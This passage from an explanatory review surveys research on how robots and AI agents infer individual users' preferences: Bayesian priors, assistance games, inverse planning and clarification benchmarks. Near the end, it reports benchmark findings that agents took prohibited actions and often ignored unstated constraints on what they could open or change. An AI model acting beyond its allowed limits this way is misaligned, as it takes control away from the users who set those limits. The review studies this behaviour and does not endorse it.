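κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is how often two workers agree, and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If two workers agree about 65% of surfaces and would agree about 40% by chance, κ is (0.65 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.42. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1. In Housekeep, about 90% of the data showed "fair to moderate" agreement, which usually means a κ between 0.2 and 0.6. The researchers measured this after keeping only the eight answers out of every ten that agreed best. Workers agreed more about tools, stationery and sports equipment, and less about fruit, medicines and packaged food.

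The benchmark also has a score that is easier to interpret: the share of workers who consider an object's final place correct. A simulated robot with full access to the workers' answers put every object in a correct place, yet it scored only 64% to 65%. This means that about one worker in three would have disagreed with a typical placement.

These disagreements add up over a whole room. Suppose a robot puts away four objects, and the owner has a 65% chance of agreeing with each placement, independently of the others. She agrees with all four only about 18% of the time (0.65⁴). Real tastes are probably not independent, so the true figure may well be higher, but it would still be far below 65% unless people who agree about one object nearly always agree about the rest.

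RoBERTa, the language model that Kant and colleagues used, didn't contain even these typical preferences in a usable form. When they had it fill in the blank in sentences about where people usually put things, it ranked surfaces no better than chance. A version of the system trained on some of the workers' answers scored 0.81 out of 1 on unfamiliar objects, compared with 0.46 for random ranking. RoBERTa is tiny by current standards, and later models have learned much more about households from text.

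### Tidying for nobody in particular

In *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning*, Kwon and colleagues used GPT-4 to find the usual way to tidy a surface. GPT-4 starts with a list of the objects and asks a yes-or-no question about each, such as whether someone has bitten into the apple. A robot arm photographs the object from an angle that GPT-4 suggests, and a vision-language model answers the question from the photo. After up to five rounds, GPT-4 picks one of five ways to deal with the object. This procedure was 27.7% more accurate on average than choosing from the list of objects alone. GPT-4 asks about the state of each object but never about what the owner wants done with it.

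The researchers tested the system on photographs of 308 objects on 70 messy surfaces. Five people chose the best option for each object, and the most popular choice counted as correct. On average, they agreed 67% of the time, close to the ceiling in Housekeep, though the task was quite different.

A person who could look at all the photographs also got some answers wrong. To find out why, Kwon and colleagues took nine questions on which this person and the system had chosen the same wrong answer, and asked a participant whether a missing preference could explain each mistake. The participant described such a preference for eight of them. The researchers used one to adjust the prompt and added the others to the remaining seven questions. Accuracy rose by 86%, which corresponds to six of the seven. This tiny test shows that GPT-4 could apply a preference, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 could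 have discovered one, because the participant had supplied preferences that would explain the majority's answers.

To explain the majority's answer about a games controller, the participant wrote that some dust on objects is acceptable. For a keyboard, the explanation was that objects shouldn't show any sign of dirt. A set of majority answers doesn't have to match the wishes of any one person, though somebody might be relaxed about controllers and strict about keyboards. A robot that follows the majority on every object could leave each owner unhappy about something.

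### Learning one person's rules

In *TidyBot*, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) object to learning where things go by averaging over many users, because some people keep shirts in a drawer and others on a shelf. Their robot starts with a few examples from its user. In one illustration, the user wants white socks and a yellow shirt in the drawer, but black and dark purple shirts in the closet. A language model summarises these examples as a rule that light clothes go in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet. It then applies the rule to clothes the user hasn't mentioned, so navy socks go in the closet.

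The model needs world knowledge to classify navy as dark, but it gets the rule from the examples. In the same illustration, a model that received no examples put socks in the drawer and shirts in the closet, which is sensible but doesn't follow this user's rule.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 96 written scenarios, each with two to five places to put things. The table shows how often the language model, a version of GPT-3, chose the right place for objects that weren't among the examples.

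| What the model used | Correct placements |
|---|---|
| Common sense only | 45.6% |
| The user's examples | 78.5% |
| Its own summary of the examples | 91.2% |
| A person's summary of the examples | 97.5% |

Random placement would have been right roughly 30% of the time, so common sense helped, but two examples for each place helped far more. The 45.6% figure doesn't measure how often defaults would suit real households, because Wu and colleagues deliberately included many different ways of sorting things, such as by material or by separating summer clothes from winter clothes.

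Their comparison of language models tells us more about the difference between knowing where things usually go and learning where a particular user wants them. Using common sense alone, Google's PaLM scored 49.6%, slightly better than GPT-3. When both models summarised the user's examples, PaLM scored only 75.7%, compared with GPT-3's 91.2%.

On a real robot, TidyBot put away 85% of 240 objects correctly. The language model chose the right place for every object that the camera located, so the failures came from seeing and handling the objects. Forty people compared TidyBot's placements with those of a simpler method that puts each new object with the most similar example. They preferred TidyBot's placements 47% of the time and the simpler method's 19%, and otherwise had no preference. However, they were judging how well each result matched somebody else's examples, not whether it matched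 their own wishes.

A robot can learn the wrong preferences if it takes its examples from the current state of a room. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) points out that most methods for personalised tidying assume that everything already in place is where the user wants it. But a sock may be on the sofa because the user keeps socks there, or because somebody dropped it. The paper's system leaves irrelevant objects alone and passes only uncertain decisions to a language model.

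### The case for defaults

An agent can act on what people usually want without the user having to tell it anything. Abbo, Lenaerts and Belpaeme (2026, *Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning*) had GPT-4o decide when a small robot should start cleaning a living room, though the robot only drove around as if it were vacuuming. GPT-4o was given the time and a view of the room, but no information about the residents' habits. The robot waited when someone on the sofa was watching television, because of the noise, but started cleaning when the same person was looking at a phone. It also waited when a dog was running about nearby, to avoid hurting or frightening the dog.

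Most people would probably be satisfied with these decisions, and nobody had to write rules about televisions or dogs. But Abbo and colleagues didn't measure how often the robot decided correctly, and they acknowledge that the right decision depends heavily on the people involved. Someone reading on a phone may want quiet as much as someone watching a film.

Kwon and colleagues argue that common sense stays useful as a prior, or starting estimate, when the robot can learn about its owner, because she then has to explain only where her wishes are unusual. They also point out that asking is expensive. Whether a default is worth using therefore depends on how often it is right and what a mistake costs. If p is the probability that the default is right, and asking would settle the matter, the robot should act on the default when:

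(1 − p) × cost of a mistake < cost of asking

Suppose p is 0.65, close to the agreement in Housekeep. If the owner needs 30 seconds to move a tin of soup from the wrong shelf, she loses 10.5 seconds on average when the robot guesses. Answering a question would take her 15 seconds, so the robot shouldn't ask. If the object is her medicine and she would spend 20 minutes looking for it, she loses seven minutes on average, and the robot should ask. Medicines were among the objects that Housekeep's workers disagreed about most.

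An average of 65% can also hide large differences between people. A default might suit one owner nearly every time and another hardly ever, so people with unusual habits would have to correct the robot most often. They would benefit most from an agent that could learn their wishes, but building one would not raise a developer's score on a test that checks answers against the majority's.

A language model's default isn't necessarily typical of people. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) had six models choose between pairs of answers that expressed opposite values. Without information about a user, the models tended to favour secular answers and, less strongly, answers that put self-expression above physical and economic security. In the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs, 29% of the respondents that Ghate and colleagues classified had both leanings.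 The largest group, 41%, had neither. By this measure, most of these respondents would want the models to depart from their defaults.

### Telling a model to put privacy first

A default can be useful even if it often doesn't match what the user wants, as long as the agent drops it when the user asks for something else. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested this with ten vision-language models that robotics researchers use. In one scene, there is water on the hallway floor and a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. A robot that prioritizes safety would mop the floor, while one that prioritizes her feelings would try to comfort her.

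The benchmark contains 8,707 scenes and 59,612 possible actions, or about seven per scene. Each scene has a picture from the robot's viewpoint and a description of what the robot is doing and what has happened so far. Language models wrote the scenes around real respondents to the World Values Survey, using details such as their age, family and job. They also proposed the actions, predicted how the people in the scene would react, and used these reactions to identify which value each action served. An image generator made the pictures. Automatic checks and about 30 hours of work by one researcher removed nearly half of the original 16,000 scenes.

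GPT-5.4 mini sorted the values into ten categories, such as safety, privacy, efficiency and accommodation, which means fitting in with what people are doing. Han and colleagues first had each model choose the action it considered most appropriate, five times per scene with the options in different orders. They summarised its preferences with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each category i a weight wᵢ:

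P(i preferred to j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

If safety has a weight of 3 and privacy a weight of 1, the model chooses the safe action over the private one three times in four. The ten models generally favoured safety and accommodation over privacy, although earlier studies found that privacy concerns affect people's willingness to use household robots.

The researchers then told each model which value to prioritise. They called a case "matched" if the model's default action already served that value, and "conflicting" if it didn't. The last column shows conflicting cases in which the prompt named something more specific than a category, such as "protecting a labeled-allergy-sensitive item".

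| Model | Matched | Conflicting | Conflicting, specific value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 77.8% | 18.5% | 26.4% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-2B | 71.8% | 13.4% | 15.9% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 78.7% | 17.6% | 23.7% |
| Molmo2-8B | 76.3% | 19.6% | 27.0% |
| Molmo2-ER | 70.9% | 20.4% | 28.5% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 69.1% | 19.7% | 24.4% |
| InternVL3-2B | 65.3% | 16.8% | 21.3% |
| InternVL3-8B | 79.7% | 24.6% | 31.2% |
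| InternVL3.5-8B | 76.3% | 20.7% | 28.4% |
| RLDX-1-VLM | 72.9% | 21.9% | 25.6% |
| Random choice | about 35% | about 20% | not given |

The matched scores are weak evidence that the models follow instructions. A model that ignored the instruction and always repeated its default would score 100% on matched cases and 0% on conflicting ones. The real models did change their choices, either because of the instruction or because they were inconsistent, but they rarely changed to the right action. In conflicting cases, six of the ten models did worse than random choice, some only slightly.

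The models may have done badly partly because they didn't know which actions served which values. Han and colleagues tested this separately by having the models name the value that an action served. When a model had named it correctly, its accuracy in conflicting cases was higher, but still only 15.9% to 29.3%. A model that recognised that an action protects someone's privacy usually still didn't choose it when the prompt put privacy first.

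Han and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B on 70% of the scenes, with the requested value in the prompt and the right action as the answer. On scenes it hadn't seen, its accuracy in conflicting cases rose from 18% to 78%. The model had two billion parameters both before and after training, so its small size can't fully explain the original failures. Its improvement on other tests was modest. For example, its accuracy at choosing written replies that expressed a requested value rose from 48% to 53.5%. It may have partly learned how the labelling model matches household actions to values, which is less useful elsewhere.

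### What the benchmark can't settle

The other models Han and colleagues tested were small too, mostly between two and eight billion parameters. They left out general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini because they wanted to study models used in robotics. They considered including Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, but running it on more than 8,000 images would have cost too much and exceeded its usage limits. We therefore can't tell from the results how the most capable robot planners behave.

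Nobody lived in the homes, and language models generated the residents' reactions. The benchmark also treats each action as serving only one main value. Comforting the woman in the hallway might keep her from slipping as well as make her feel better, so an answer that the benchmark marks as wrong could be reasonable for a model told to prioritise safety.

Owners also rarely talk about values in the abstract. Someone who wants privacy is more likely to tell the robot to stay out of the bathroom. The models generally did better when the prompt described a specific concern, although the best model still succeeded in only 31% of conflicting cases. They might do even better with an ordinary request that names the action, but they would then have much less to infer.

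### Larger models

Larger models seem much easier to move away from their defaults, at least in writing. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro, dilemmas that each set two of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values against each other. For example, a government plan to collect everyone's data to prevent terrorism set security against people's freedom to direct their own lives. The models answered once without a role, once as a supporter of one side, such as a security official, and once as a supporter of the other, such as a civil-rights activist.

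GPT-4o then rated how strongly each answer expressed the value. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the rating was highest when the model played a supporter of the value, lower when it had no role, and lowest when it played an opponent. GPT-5.6 Sol followed this order for all ten values. The researchers also told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as someone governed entirely by one named value. That value ranked first in all 20 cases, including hedonism, which GPT-5.2 had ranked last without the instruction.

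This result is very different from the one in RobotValues, but the experiments differed in more than size. Zhang and colleagues used text without pictures and gave more forceful instructions. Their models also wrote their own answers, while Han and colleagues' models had to pick one action from a list. A model might write a good argument for privacy and still choose the safe action when it plans for a robot.

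Some of the larger models' preferences were also hard to shift. Even when the researchers invited criticism of a value, all ten models gave neutral or favourable answers about self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). But when the prompt demanded an immediate choice in an emergency, all ten gave security a higher priority than before. The default that an owner is used to may therefore change in an emergency.

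Users may also provide more information than a model can use well. Ghate and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a user profile with about 200 statements of the person's values and four preferences about writing style. The best model chose the answer that suited the user about 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%, partly because the researchers had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged correctly when given just those statements. When one answer fitted the user's values and the other fitted their preferred style, the models usually chose the style unless the prompt gave an order of priority. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may be better at finding the relevant statements.

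A model that reliably put privacy first would still have to learn what privacy means to the robot's owner, who may be happy for the robot to collect laundry from the bedroom or may not want it to go in at all.

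## How can an agent work out what its own principal wants?

A robot whose owner asks for privacy can learn what she means by it from what she says and does. If she shuts the bedroom door whenever the robot comes near, she probably doesn't want it to collect the laundry, though she may only be keeping out a draught. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which such evidence should change the robot's beliefs:

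P(wish | words, behaviour, world) ∝ P(words, behaviour | wish, world) × P(wish)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of a wish after the robot has seen the evidence. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the robot computes the right side for every wish it is considering and rescales the results to add up to 1. P(wish) is the prior, the probability of the wish before any evidence from this owner. The other factor is the likelihood, the probability that somebody with that wish, in that situation, would say and do what the owner did.

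A language model's knowledge of typical preferences can supply the prior. Its world knowledge can inform the likelihood, because what people do to get what they want depends on which actions are possible and what they lead to. But neither kind of knowledge is specific to this owner, so until she says or does something, the posterior equals the prior, and the robot believes the same about her as about every other owner.

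### A hammer on the windowsill

Suppose the robot finds a hammer on the kitchen windowsill and puts it in the toolbox. In this invented example, 90% of owners want their hammer in the toolbox and 10% want it left on the windowsill. The next day, the robot sees the owner put the hammer back on the windowsill. An owner who wants it in the toolbox would do that 5% of the time, perhaps because she was about to use it again. An owner who wants it on the windowsill would do it 60% of the time, and otherwise wouldn't notice or wouldn't bother.

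Typical wish: 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045

Unusual wish: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06

The probability of the unusual wish rises from 10% to 0.06 / 0.105, or about 57%. The robot has learned something about this owner, but its knowledge of hammers and toolboxes hasn't changed.

World knowledge can change what the robot should infer from her action. If the robot knows that she is halfway through putting up a shelf, it should expect that even an owner with the typical wish would put the hammer back about half the time. The likelihood of her action is then 0.5 under the typical wish and 0.6 under the unusual one, so the probability of the unusual wish rises to only 12%. A robot that didn't know about the shelf would treat her action as stronger evidence of the unusual wish than it is.

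Words provide evidence in the same way. An owner with the unusual wish is far more likely than other owners to say "Please leave the hammer alone", so hearing it would settle the question almost at once. TidyBot relied on this kind of evidence when it took examples from its user, though its language model summarised them as a rule rather than computing probabilities.

### The price of a sharper prior

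Now suppose that 99% of owners want the hammer in the toolbox. The table shows the probability that an owner has the unusual wish after putting the hammer back once and after doing so twice, treating the two occasions as independent. Each return multiplies the odds of that wish by 12 (0.6 / 0.05).

| Prior for the typical wish | Before | After one return | After two returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 57% | 94% |
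| 0.99 | 1% | 11% | 59% |

With the sharper prior, the robot needs a second correction before it considers the unusual wish more likely than not. This caution is justified if the prior is calibrated, meaning that 99% of owners do have the typical wish. Out of 10,000 owners, 9,900 want the hammer in the toolbox, and 495 of them put it back on the windowsill for some passing reason. Of the 100 who want it on the windowsill, 60 put it back there. A robot that changed its mind after one return would be wrong about 495 owners and right about 60. The sharper prior therefore helps on average, but those 60 owners have to correct the robot at least twice.

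An overconfident prior is worse. Suppose the robot assumes that 99% of owners have the typical wish when the true figure is 90%. Of the owners who put the hammer back, 450 have the typical wish and 600 have the unusual one. The robot still considers the typical wish more likely in all 1,050 cases, so it is wrong in 600 of them. Comparing the robot's first choice with the majority's wouldn't reveal the problem, because the robot starts by putting the hammer in the toolbox with either prior.

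### Why behaviour alone isn't enough

The likelihoods of 0.05 and 0.6 depend on the assumption that people mostly act in ways that get them what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what an observer can infer without this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns R into a policy and includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

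Behaviour alone doesn't determine what the owner wants, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. For example, a planner could ignore the reward and always produce the same behaviour. The owner may want the hammer on the windowsill and act sensibly, or want it in the toolbox and reliably do the opposite of what would put it there. Under the second account, the two likelihoods swap, and the same action lowers the probability of the unusual wish from 10% to about 1%. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

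When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any such program has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and some absurd explanations need hardly any more than that. One is that she wants nothing and simply behaves as she does, and another is that she wants to do exactly what she is doing at each moment. A sensible explanation also has a reversed version, in which she wants the opposite of everything and plans as badly as possible. Turning one into the other takes only a couple of minus signs, so an agent can't use simplicity to tell a wish from its reverse.

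A sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify people's biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. This argument is informal, since nobody has defined a "sensible" explanation precisely. The result also depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, because one could design a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest program.

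To infer what a person wants from their behaviour, an observer can add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The most common is noisy rationality, the assumption that people make mistakes at random but choose better actions more often than worse ones. Another option is to start with noisy rationality and let the model of how people choose actions adapt to their systematic errors. People must already share some such assumptions, since they often agree about what somebody else wants and when that person has made a mistake.

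Looking at how a person reaches a decision can also help show what they want. In one example, Alice has a strong hand at poker, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls, which ends the hand and pays the winner. She may want the money and think her cards will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. In this hand, the two rewards are exact opposites. If the procedure in her head estimates her chances from the cards, she wants the money. But to use this evidence, the observer has to know what each part of the procedure represents, which is difficult in a computer program and much harder in a brain.

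A language model probably picks up many normative assumptions from text, since people often write about what others wanted and where they went wrong. Those assumptions may be good enough for an agent working in a kitchen. They don't refute the theorem, because even treating an owner's words as a sign of what she wants assumes that she isn't systematically saying the opposite.

### Assistance games

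A robot that has a belief about what its principal wants still needs a way to act on it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot, which researchers now call an assistance game. Both players receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the parameters θ that determine it. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it based on what the human does.

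Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard way to infer a reward function from behaviour, leaves open what the robot should do with the result. A robot that learns that somebody wants coffee in the morning should make coffee for that person, and shouldn't start wanting coffee itself. In an assistance game, the robot always aims to obtain reward for the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is a best pair of strategies, one for the human and one for the robot, that depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's belief about θ, the parameters of the human's reward function. The robot has a reason to improve that belief because a more accurate one can lead to more reward for the human.

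The human also has a reason to teach the robot what she wants. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that expects her to act this way concludes that she prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot concludes that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

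A person who knows that a robot is learning from her may therefore act differently than she would alone, and a robot that ignores this can misread her. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve these games that also allows for humans who aren't perfectly rational. In their solutions, the human teaches and the robot interprets her actions as teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that standard inverse methods can reach an "inference ceiling", because two goals may call for actions that look equivalent as ways of doing the task. For one class of games, they prove that the human and robot can resolve the uncertainty in one step if she chooses her action partly for what it reveals and the robot interprets it accordingly.

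The framework assumes that the robot pursues the human's reward. It describes how such a robot should learn and act, but not how to build one.

### Planning backwards from actions and words

To use Bayes' rule, an agent needs to know how likely a person's actions would be under each possible goal. Inverse planning gets these likelihoods by using a planner to compute how she would act given each goal, then comparing the predictions with what she did. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes the general method and adds that a language model can supply approximate likelihoods for actions.

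*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) uses a planner for actions and a language model for words. In the main test, a person and a robot share a grid with locked doors, coloured keys and four gems. The person wants one of the gems but doesn't say which. There are three red keys, and after taking a few steps she says something like "Can you pass me the red key?"

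Their system, CLIPS, starts by giving every gem the same probability, so typical preferences play no part. For each gem, a planner works out what the person and the robot should do together. CLIPS assumes noisy rationality:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

The cost of an action is the planner's estimate of the total cost of reaching the gem if the person starts with that action, and β measures how reliably she chooses low-cost actions. If β is 1 and her two options cost 5 and 7, she takes the lower-cost one 88% of the time. A step that makes sense for reaching the yellow gem but would be a detour on the way to the blue one is therefore evidence that she wants the yellow one.

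To interpret the person's words, CLIPS turns the important next steps of each plan into a formal command, such as handing over key 2. A language model then estimates the probability that someone who meant that command would use those words. CLIPS multiplies the two kinds of likelihood, updates the probability of each gem and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. It doesn't treat the robot's own actions as evidence. If it did, a robot that had been standing still might infer that the person's goal didn't require any help.

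Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 grid problems and 25 problems in VirtualHome, a household simulator with 6 to 12 possible goals. The table shows the average probability each method assigned to the true goal. A method that learned nothing would score 0.25 in the grid. A perfect score is impossible because the evidence sometimes fits several goals equally well.

| Method | Doors, keys and gems | VirtualHome |
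|---|---|---|
| CLIPS, with actions and words | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | not tested |
| Human participants | 0.67 | not tested |

The person's actions alone gave little evidence of what she wanted, but they made her words much more informative. In one household problem, she puts three plates on the table and asks for forks and knives, and the robot has to infer that she wants three of each. In a grid problem, she asks for one red key although her gem is behind two red doors, and CLIPS fetches two. With versions that took the instruction literally, the person had to put in about one and a half times as much effort. CLIPS can also act sensibly while uncertain. When the person asks it to unlock a red door and there are two, it chooses the one that leads to both of the gems she might want.

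Every gem is equally likely to be the goal at the start, so the scores can't come from knowing what people usually want. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an agent can infer a particular person's goal from her behaviour. The poor result for GPT-4V is weaker evidence about current models, because GPT-4V dates from 2023, saw only the final frame of each animation and received no worked examples.

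The person in these problems was also easy to model. The researchers designed her actions and words. After the instruction, a program played her part by following a joint plan like the ones CLIPS assumes. CLIPS also checks every goal on a complete list, which is possible when the goals are four gems but not when they include everything a person might want.

### Real people and a very long list of goals

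*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) addresses both limits without a language model. Its assistant helps a player build a house in a version of Minecraft, where more than 10⁴⁰⁰ structures are possible and only the player can see the plan. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the player will do next, and a search algorithm uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

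Trained with PPO, the algorithm behind GLAM, and without separate predictions, the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Early in training, most of its guesses about blocks were wrong and lowered the reward, so doing nothing was safer. The new method built 27% of the structure and reduced the number of blocks that a simulated player had to place or break from 200 to 158.

The team also compared models of the player with real people. After five minutes, simulated players trained only to maximise the reward had completed about 96% of a house, while the human participants had completed 42%. These models also predicted people's next actions poorly. Models that imitated recordings of people did far better, and the team trained its final assistant with a combination of imitation and planning. Noisy rationality may be enough to avoid the absurd explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann describe,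 but it can still describe people's behaviour poorly.

Real players rated the finished assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. They particularly liked how the finished assistant learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. As in the hammer example, one small action changed the assistant's belief about the whole plan. The assistant's prior came from the houses it saw during training, so a player with an unusual design would probably have to correct it more often.

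### Goals that come up in conversation

A language model can write down possible goals in ordinary words, so nobody has to list them in advance. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called GOOD that does this during a conversation. It instructs a language model to play somebody with a particular goal and computes how probable the user's remark then is. "I'd like something sweet" is more probable from somebody who wants cocoa than from somebody who wants noodles. GOOD also repeats the calculation without stating a goal. If the remark is most probable that way, the list is probably missing a goal, and a language model proposes new ones.

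In a separate test of the likelihoods, the researchers took multiple-choice questions with five answers and rephrased each answer four times. The model had to identify which of the 20 rephrasings best predicted the wording of the correct answer. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters chose a rephrasing of the correct answer 94.4% of the time, while the 70-billion-parameter model did so 88.3% of the time. The test mainly required recognising a paraphrase, which is much easier than inferring an unstated wish. But it shows that a larger model, which presumably knows more, doesn't always give better likelihoods.

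Ma and colleagues then tested the whole system as a grocery shopper and as a simulated household robot. Another language model played the users, each with a written profile. In both settings, human raters preferred the system's results to those of a version that tracked goals but asked a language model directly which goal was most likely. They showed no significant preference for it over a version that kept no list of goals and acted on the conversation itself. With only 13 raters for one setting and 19 for the other, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but it gives little reason to think a language model needs explicit Bayesian inference to follow a conversation.

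*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, revises the method and extends assistance games to goals that change during the conversation. For example, a user might first ask for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for twelve, and then ask for it to be made without dairy. A language model now compares sets of goals two at a time and judges which fits the conversation better. The agent acts on the sets that consistently win these comparisons.

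On 30 multiple-choice questions, this ranking method was right every time when versions of the correct answer were on the list. Asking a model directly for the most likely goal, or for a probability for each, gave the right answer 56% to 63% of the time. When a language model had to write the list itself, the ranking method's accuracy fell to 33%, about the same as the others, so ranking was no longer the main difficulty. A goal that isn't on the list effectively has a prior of zero, so no evidence can raise its probability until somebody adds it. ELLM had the same problem with the pickaxe, which its language model never suggested.

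Typical preferences therefore affect both the prior and the choice of which wishes to consider. If the owner keeps the hammer on the windowsill to prop the window open, a language model may not generate that explanation, however often she puts the hammer back.

In longer tests on shopping, household chores and two kinds of programming, at least one version of the new method matched or beat the versions that worked from the conversation or a summary of it. It cost somewhat more to run. Language models again played the users and gave most of the scores.

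### When an answer is worth having

An agent can also gather evidence by asking. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who says she wants a quick Italian dinner and puts water on to boil. The robot infers that she wants pasta and fetches some, then asks whether she would like red or white sauce. It asks only if it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty enough to justify the interruption. This method made significantly fewer mistakes than the alternatives the researchers tried.

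In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) object that an answer can reduce uncertainty without being useful. If the kitchen contains only tomatoes, the robot will make red sauce whatever the person says. Their system, REVOIR, instead estimates the value of information, or how much the answer is likely to improve the result.

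The hammer example shows how this value depends on the prior. Suppose putting the hammer in the right place is worth 1 and the wrong place 0. After one return, the robot with the prior of 0.9 would be right 57% of the time if it guessed, so a reliable answer is worth 0.43. The robot with the prior of 0.99 would expect to be right 89% of the time, so to that robot the answer is worth only 0.11. If being asked a question is as bad for the owner as losing 0.2, only the first robot should ask. A sharper prior therefore makes an unusual owner harder to recognise and the robot less likely to ask her.

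REVOIR treats the conversation as an assistance game. A language model proposes possible intentions and scores how well each fits what the user has said. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid the model's raw word probabilities because typos and text length can distort them, a problem SayCan's scores also had.

The evaluation of REVOIR used simulated cooking tasks in which each user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. For users it hadn't encountered, REVOIR satisfied 49.5% of the preferences with no examples of other users' preferences in the prompt, and 56% with them. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. The examples contained no information about the new users, so the improvement fits the idea that a better prior helps on average. But the average doesn't show how the examples affected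 the new users who were least like the users in them.

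## Do agents notice when an instruction leaves the wish open?

REVOIR's designers built in a step that compares asking with acting. Most agents have no such step, so they ask only if the language model detects that something is missing.

Suppose a user tells a coding agent, "The dates in the export are wrong, please fix them." The user hasn't said which file writes the export, but the agent can find this missing fact by searching the code. The user also hasn't said whether the third of April should appear as 03/04 or 04/03. This is a missing wish, and it has to come from the user, because the export code contains only the format the user has just called wrong.

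Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, make the same distinction with an airline customer who wants a later flight. One agent asks what the customer prefers, but also asks for a ticket number it could have looked up. Another looks up the reservation and the available flights, but never asks what "later" means and books the wrong flight. Of 19,022 events from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, 89.1% concerned information from the world and 10.9% information from the user. An agent could therefore improve a lot on such tasks by getting better at looking things up, without getting better at noticing when the user hasn't said what they want.

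Agents don't always look up missing facts either. In *EpiSEM-Bench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid facts such as a payment limit from an agent's ordinary tools but left them available through a separate audit tool. All ten models took fewer prohibited actions when they had the audit tool, but they differed in how often they used it.

When an instruction leaves out a detail, an agent can sometimes infer it from the user's past activity. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a phone, separates such details from those the agent can learn only by asking, such as what is special about the present occasion.

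### Which gaps lead to a question

For *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions and transcribing audio. One version was complete. The others left the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (what the agent may open or change) either ambiguous or missing. The team tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

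| What the instruction left open | Agent asked | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | not given | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
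| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

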